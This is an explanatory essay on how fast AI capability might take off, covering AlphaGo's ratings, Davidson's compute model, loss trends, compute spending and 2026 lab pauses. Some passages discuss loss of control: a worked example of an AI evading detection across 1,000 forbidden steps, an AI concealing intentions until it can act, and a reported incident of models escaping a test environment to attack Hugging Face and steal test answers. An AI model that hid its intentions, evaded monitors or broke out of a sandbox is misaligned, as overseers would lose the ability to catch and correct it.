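In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Earlier Go programs had played at the level of strong amateurs, so to outsiders AlphaGo seemed to have skipped most of the professional ranks.

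DeepMind later published Elo ratings for its versions of the program.

| Version | Date | Rating | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | About 115 points |
| Won 60 online games against professionals | Around New Year 2017 | 4,858 | About 115 points |

Inside the company, then, progress was very fast but steady. The second version was rated 595 points above the first, which means it should win about 97% of games between them. Three ratings are too few to establish a trend, and the versions ran on different hardware, but the ratings give no sign of a sudden leap between the two famous matches.

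Christiano and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from AlphaGo. Christiano pointed out that DeepMind had put far more engineering effort into Go than anyone before it, so he would measure progress against spending as well as time. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo contained little new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Branwen added that progress with the older search method had stagnated, and that programs relying on it alone still could not match human champions in 2021.

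ChatGPT's release seemed sudden to the public, but OpenAI's researchers had watched its models improve gradually. Developers who see each intermediate version can test their safety methods on it. Governments and the public see only what the company releases, so even steady progress can shock them.

### Hidden jumps and public sensations

A company could train a model five years ahead of the trend at planning, hacking and deceiving people without making headlines, if it had no customers and used the model only for its own research. Another company could gain 100 million users in a week by putting a year-old model on a friendlier website.

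Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop them. The hidden model poses a much greater risk of this, because a model's abilities determine whether it could evade monitoring or copy itself to other computers. Its developers would also have tested their safety methods only on far weaker systems. The popular website could cause harm on a huge scale through misuse or bad advice, but its model is no better at escaping control than it was the year before.

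ChatGPT's launch resembled a website suddenly becoming popular, so it was not an example of the jump in capability that Yudkowsky fears. The lack of such a jump in 2022 is only weak evidence about whether much more capable systems will make one.

Even gradual improvement could end in a sudden loss of control. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal only 95% of its intentions would behave well and wait, while one that could conceal everything would act. For illustration, suppose an AI needs to take 1,000 forbidden steps to escape, each with the same independent risk of detection. Cutting that risk from 1% to 0.01% per step would raise its chance of escaping undetected from almost zero to about 90%.

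| Chance that overseers notice each step | Chance that the AI completes all 1,000 unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

If the AI became ten times better at hiding each year, its chance of escape would go from almost nothing to 90% in two years. The detection rate would follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But better monitoring could cancel out the AI's improvement, and a real AI might get caught many times before it escaped.

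### Continuous but fast

In Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, AI progress is both continuous and fast. Scott Alexander compares it in Astral Codex Ten to Mount Everest, where the slopes are continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He measures the distance in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms:

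```
years = log(required increase in effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)
```

If the last stage required 1,000 times more effective compute and the supply grew tenfold a year, that stage would take three years. If AI's help with research raised growth to a hundredfold a year, it would take a year and a half. These figures are invented, but Davidson's central estimate is also about three years. He gives about a 10% chance that the transition takes less than three months, 25% that it takes less than a year and 80% that it takes less than ten years.

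These estimates show why delays of a year or two matter. The table compares the estimates with the delays after GPT-3.5 reached OpenAI's API in March 2022.

| Response | Delay | Chance that Davidson's transition would already be over |
|---|---|---|
| Mass use and a rise in exposed companies' shares | 8 months | 10–25% |
| Surge in demand for chips | 14 months | 25–50% |
| Faster growth in capital spending | About 2 years | 25–50% |

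A two-year delay would matter little in a takeoff that lasted a decade, but it would take up most of a three-year takeoff. People may react faster now, since investors sold software shares only weeks after Anthropic released Cowork, but they may also keep misjudging what they see.

People inside AI companies would probably have longer to react. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. If he measures the transition from 20% to 100% automation of AI research instead of the whole economy, the chance that it happens within three years falls from about 50% to 30%.

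### Slow diffusion and world output

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy. New methods have to become reliable products, and organizations then have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to rearrange their buildings and production lines around it.

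In their view, ChatGPT's user numbers exaggerate how far AI has spread. The survey that found almost 40% of working-age Americans using generative AI also suggested that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Trying a free website is much easier than reorganizing a hospital to use AI. Paid, intensive use can also grow quickly, as it has with coding agents, but software companies can test the results automatically and have few regulations to satisfy.

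Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that AI can become much more capable well before it has large economic effects. They think this delay gives society time to adapt, but Yudkowsky thinks it removes a warning, because an AI that can take over would not wait for customers to adopt it or regulators to approve it. Their disagreement is about whether AI could gain great power without first spreading through the economy.

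World economic growth has not yet accelerated. It has averaged about 3% a year since ChatGPT's launch, close to the usual pace and far below the 19% in Christiano's prediction. Even in the investment boom, the largest data-center operators expect to spend only about $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, which is less than 0.3% of the roughly $115 trillion the world produces in a year.

Neither Christiano's nor Yudkowsky's prediction required economic growth to have changed by now, but time is becoming a problem for Christiano's. A four-year doubling of world output that began in January 2027 would not finish until the end of 2030. If AI became able to double world output in a single year before then, his prediction would fail even if AI capability had risen smoothly.

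### A smooth trend that steepened

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its base models predict text. The paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposes this measure, called loss or log-perplexity, as a common yardstick for AI developers. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and another 12.5%, its loss is about 1.39, the same as if it had given both 25%.

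*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 25%, a year at the old pace would raise this to 25.6%, and a year at the new pace would raise it to 29.2%.

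By AI Impacts' method, OpenAI made as much progress in the nine months to November as it would have made in about 5.3 years at the old rate, which put it about 4.6 years ahead of trend. At the same pace, it would pass the ten-year threshold in the autumn of 2027. Several models contributed, so progress sped up over several steps rather than in a single jump. Even in a very crowded field, a forecast that extended the earlier trend would still have been badly wrong.

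The old trend may have been unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its base models for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the acceleration was a return to the normal pace. Changes in how the models divide text into tokens could also have distorted the curve, and the sample of code was small.

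Loss is also an unreliable guide to what finished models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). In 2026, by contrast, loss broke its trend but two broad measures of capability did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

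ChatGPT's release is good evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth curves. When OpenAI published its chart, he remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Christiano's offer to predict test results and revenue looks more useful, since those measure what people want AI to do.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that was great at it. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI's own contributions, fits that prediction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with more computing power, so doubling the overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.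 If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, then:

```
research output = √(labor × experimental computing power)
```

With the same computing power, tripling research output would take nine times as much labor. Cotra therefore gives a range of four to nine times as much labor, and suggests about ten times to allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

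*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers another explanation. The pace of OpenAI's progress doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. METR had access to unpublished internal evidence, which is a reason to give its explanation more weight, but the public data fit both explanations.

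Davidson responded to METR's findings in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks society could not handle.

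## How a public jump can change the speed of takeoff and the warning before it

ChatGPT's launch may have helped cause later jumps in capability, though it was not one itself. A popular product attracts money, the money pays for chips and researchers, and the stronger models they produce can attract even more attention. This loop could speed up takeoff. But a surprising launch also gives the public warning, so people disagree about whether releasing AI early makes takeoff safer.

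### From attention to stronger models

Each step in the loop takes time, and building data centers usually takes longest.

| Step | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to money | 2 to 6 months | Microsoft announced its larger investment in OpenAI after 8 weeks, and Nvidia forecast its surge in sales after 25 |
| Money to a new data center | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Sites that use about a gigawatt, enough for a million American homes |
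| Delivered chips to working chips | About 3 months, later a few weeks | CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips |
| Working chips to a trained model | Up to about 9 months | The largest training runs |

The range of construction times comes from GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 2.1 years as typical. CoreWeave's delay is from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI expects that training runs longer than nine months won't be worthwhile.

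A company with space for more chips could train a new model within a year or so of a surge of attention. One that needed a new gigawatt site would take about three years. The money that ChatGPT attracted in early 2023 came too late for GPT-4, which had already finished training. It could have affected ordinary training runs from about 2024 and runs in the largest new data centers from about 2026.

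Money can also buy computing power that already exists. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The deal gave Anthropic more computing power without adding any to the world's supply. Hiring often works the same way. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, but moving researchers between companies does not increase the number of experts in the field.

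### Training compute before and after 2022

If the loop had strongly accelerated AI, the computation used to train the largest models should have grown faster after ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found no clear sign of this by May 2024. Training computation for notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010 and 4.4-fold a year since February 2022. The second estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8, so Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

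Three very large models extend the comparison to 2025. The last is xAI's Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI lists as the largest known.

| Model | Release | Calculations in training | Yearly growth since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4.5-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.0-fold |

Growth was slightly slower after GPT-4 than before it. But companies now publish little about their largest models, so someone may have trained a bigger one in secret.

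The world's supply of AI chips grew unusually fast after the launch. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs stayed on their old trend, so much of the new capacity must have gone to answering users' questions, running experiments and other kinds of AI. Even at the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply.

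But staying on the trend became much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. The cost of the largest runs should therefore grow by this factor:

```
yearly growth in cost = 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4
```

Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost more than $4 billion three years later. Costs were already rising before ChatGPT. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that they had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A few committed backers can pay for the early years of such a trend, but the later years require many customers, or investors who expect the company to attract them. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would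 spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, 50 times Microsoft's first investment in the company.

Epoch AI found that developers of the largest models used 1.69 times as many chips each year. The rest of the growth in computing power came from faster chips and longer training. If the extra money had not come and the number of chips had stopped growing after GPT-4, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 3.4 times less computing power, a delay of about ten months at the usual pace. This estimate is rough. ChatGPT's real effect could be smaller, because GPT-4 and Google's profits would have paid for some growth anyway, or larger, because faster chips and longer runs also cost money. The money most likely sustained a trend that would otherwise have slowed.

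### Less room for a sudden expansion

Early spending on AI could make the last stage of takeoff less abrupt. Epoch AI suggests that AI experiments before 2018 used far less computing power than was available (a "compute overhang"). Researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. If AI had remained a small field until somebody learned to automate AI research, that person might have been able to buy 100 times as much computing power within a few years.

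Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Nobody could increase it a hundredfold now, because that would take nearly everything the world produces.

Individual companies still have room to expand. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so taking over the rest would give them five to seven times as much computing power. If they quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% of that supply within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year.

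ChatGPT may therefore have given safety researchers less time before takeoff but made takeoff somewhat slower. Whether this was better overall depends on how useful the lost years would have been.

### Whether early release is safer

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, argues that releasing a series of increasingly strong models gives people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. It also lets developers learn from mistakes while these are still small, so there are fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". If companies instead kept their models secret until they had built something very powerful, the public would have to adjust to years of progress at once. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the drawbacks, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from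 sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that the gradual view also suits OpenAI's business.

Scott Alexander objected in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that a company can release models gradually without hurrying to build the next one. It could wait until society had adapted to each model and safety researchers had learned all they could from it. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had 8 years left instead of 20.

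Those years may have been less useful than they seem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei now considers the 2023 letter calling for a pause premature. The models of that time could not act as coherent agents, and he compares studying their alignment to studying bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, a long pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. But this also weakens OpenAI's argument, because public use of such models could not have taught researchers much about controlling agents either.

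The record since 2022 partly supports both sides. ChatGPT made far more people aware of AI, and feared harms have not always followed the release of stronger models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes polls in June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. But such polls could easily miss attacks on companies and governments.

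As critics feared, the launch also pushed Google and others to release chatbots they had been holding back, and more developers now build advanced models. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the number of organizations trying to build superintelligence was "rapidly increasing". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. If a closed model proves dangerous, society may have only those few months to prepare before others can run a similar model without its maker's safeguards. Google and Meta were already building language models before ChatGPT, so it did not cause all of this competition.

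Gradual release does little to protect against accidents inside a laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

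### Forecasts of the public response

In a written debate with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that public alarm about AI would produce the policies that safety advocates wanted. He pointed to Covid, which had alarmed the world. American regulators still worked at a leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. Politicians were not even discussing many of the measures he thought obvious.

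He also imagined what developers would do if an AI began to avoid actions they might detect as bad. Most likely, they would be pleased with its good behavior. They might recognize the danger and stop to fix it if they had what he called "unrealistic amounts of dignity". But he thought they would fail to fix it, and that if they did not go ahead, someone else would.

The first year after ChatGPT's launch mostly fits his forecast. Public concern rose and governments held hearings and a summit, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

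The events of 2026 fit less well. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they wanted outside help. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind.

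Some laboratories slowed down on their own, at least briefly. OpenAI paused part of its work on advanced models after the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

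On 30 November, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). The two men and Ilya Sutskever had written earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence*, that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Altman was now asking for limits, not a complete stop, but this was still a marked change in emphasis.

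Anthropic announced the same day that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

The US government intervened too. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interventions were forceful, but Nolan describes them as having few rules and little transparency, unlike the careful system many safety advocates had wanted.

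The most worried people want measures that are still far from becoming policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will require many years of slower progress. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

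Yudkowsky was therefore largely right about policy but too pessimistic about developers' willingness to stop and work on safety. Public alarm alone was not enough to make them pause, though. They did so only after AI agents had attacked another company, nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, and their pauses have lasted weeks rather than years.

### How the gap can reopen

Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models for eight months when ChatGPT came out. The public would now miss more progress during a delay that long. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about four points every eight months before reasoning models, and they now rise by more than nine, or about 14 points a year.

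Outsiders are also less able to check for themselves than they were in 2022. Anyone with an OpenAI account could have found out then how good GPT-3.5 was, although GPT-4 remained secret. The strongest models of 2026 are available only inside the companies that built them. OpenAI's record of its models' losses includes an internal model, which Cotra and Denain marked separately and left out of their trend lines.

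The losses suggest how large the next public surprise could be. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures; lower numbers mean better prediction.

| Model or level | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

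Going from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the pace of 2022–2025, but five to six months at the pace since February 2026. At the faster pace, a company that kept its progress secret for six months could release an improvement in loss as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Loss is an imperfect guide to ability, so users might notice a much larger or smaller change than that comparison suggests.

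A model can also speed up research before the public sees it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outsiders pay, was recently doubling about every month. By the time a model is released, its makers might have already used it to build a stronger one.

### What disclosure and early access would change

Publishing test results or losses lets experts follow a company's progress without the company releasing the model. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures help competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Such figures are unlikely to prepare the public, because a teacher or a bank cannot work out from a fall in loss what the next model will do. Reports on particular abilities would be more useful, but the company still decides what goes into them. Amodei admits this is true of Anthropic's reports, which run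 to hundreds of pages. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Giving a government access to a model before release informs officials sooner, but a longer wait makes the jump larger when the public finally sees the model. At the present pace, a four-week delay adds about one point on Epoch AI's index to that jump, which is worth accepting for a useful safety test. A six-month review would add seven points, and officials could not help hospitals or businesses prepare for the model if they had to keep its abilities secret.

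*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Patel's rule would stop a company from using one secret model to build the next, but it would not force the release of a model used only for other purposes. The rule could also expose the public to a dangerous model sooner, and each popular release would bring in more money for the next round of training.
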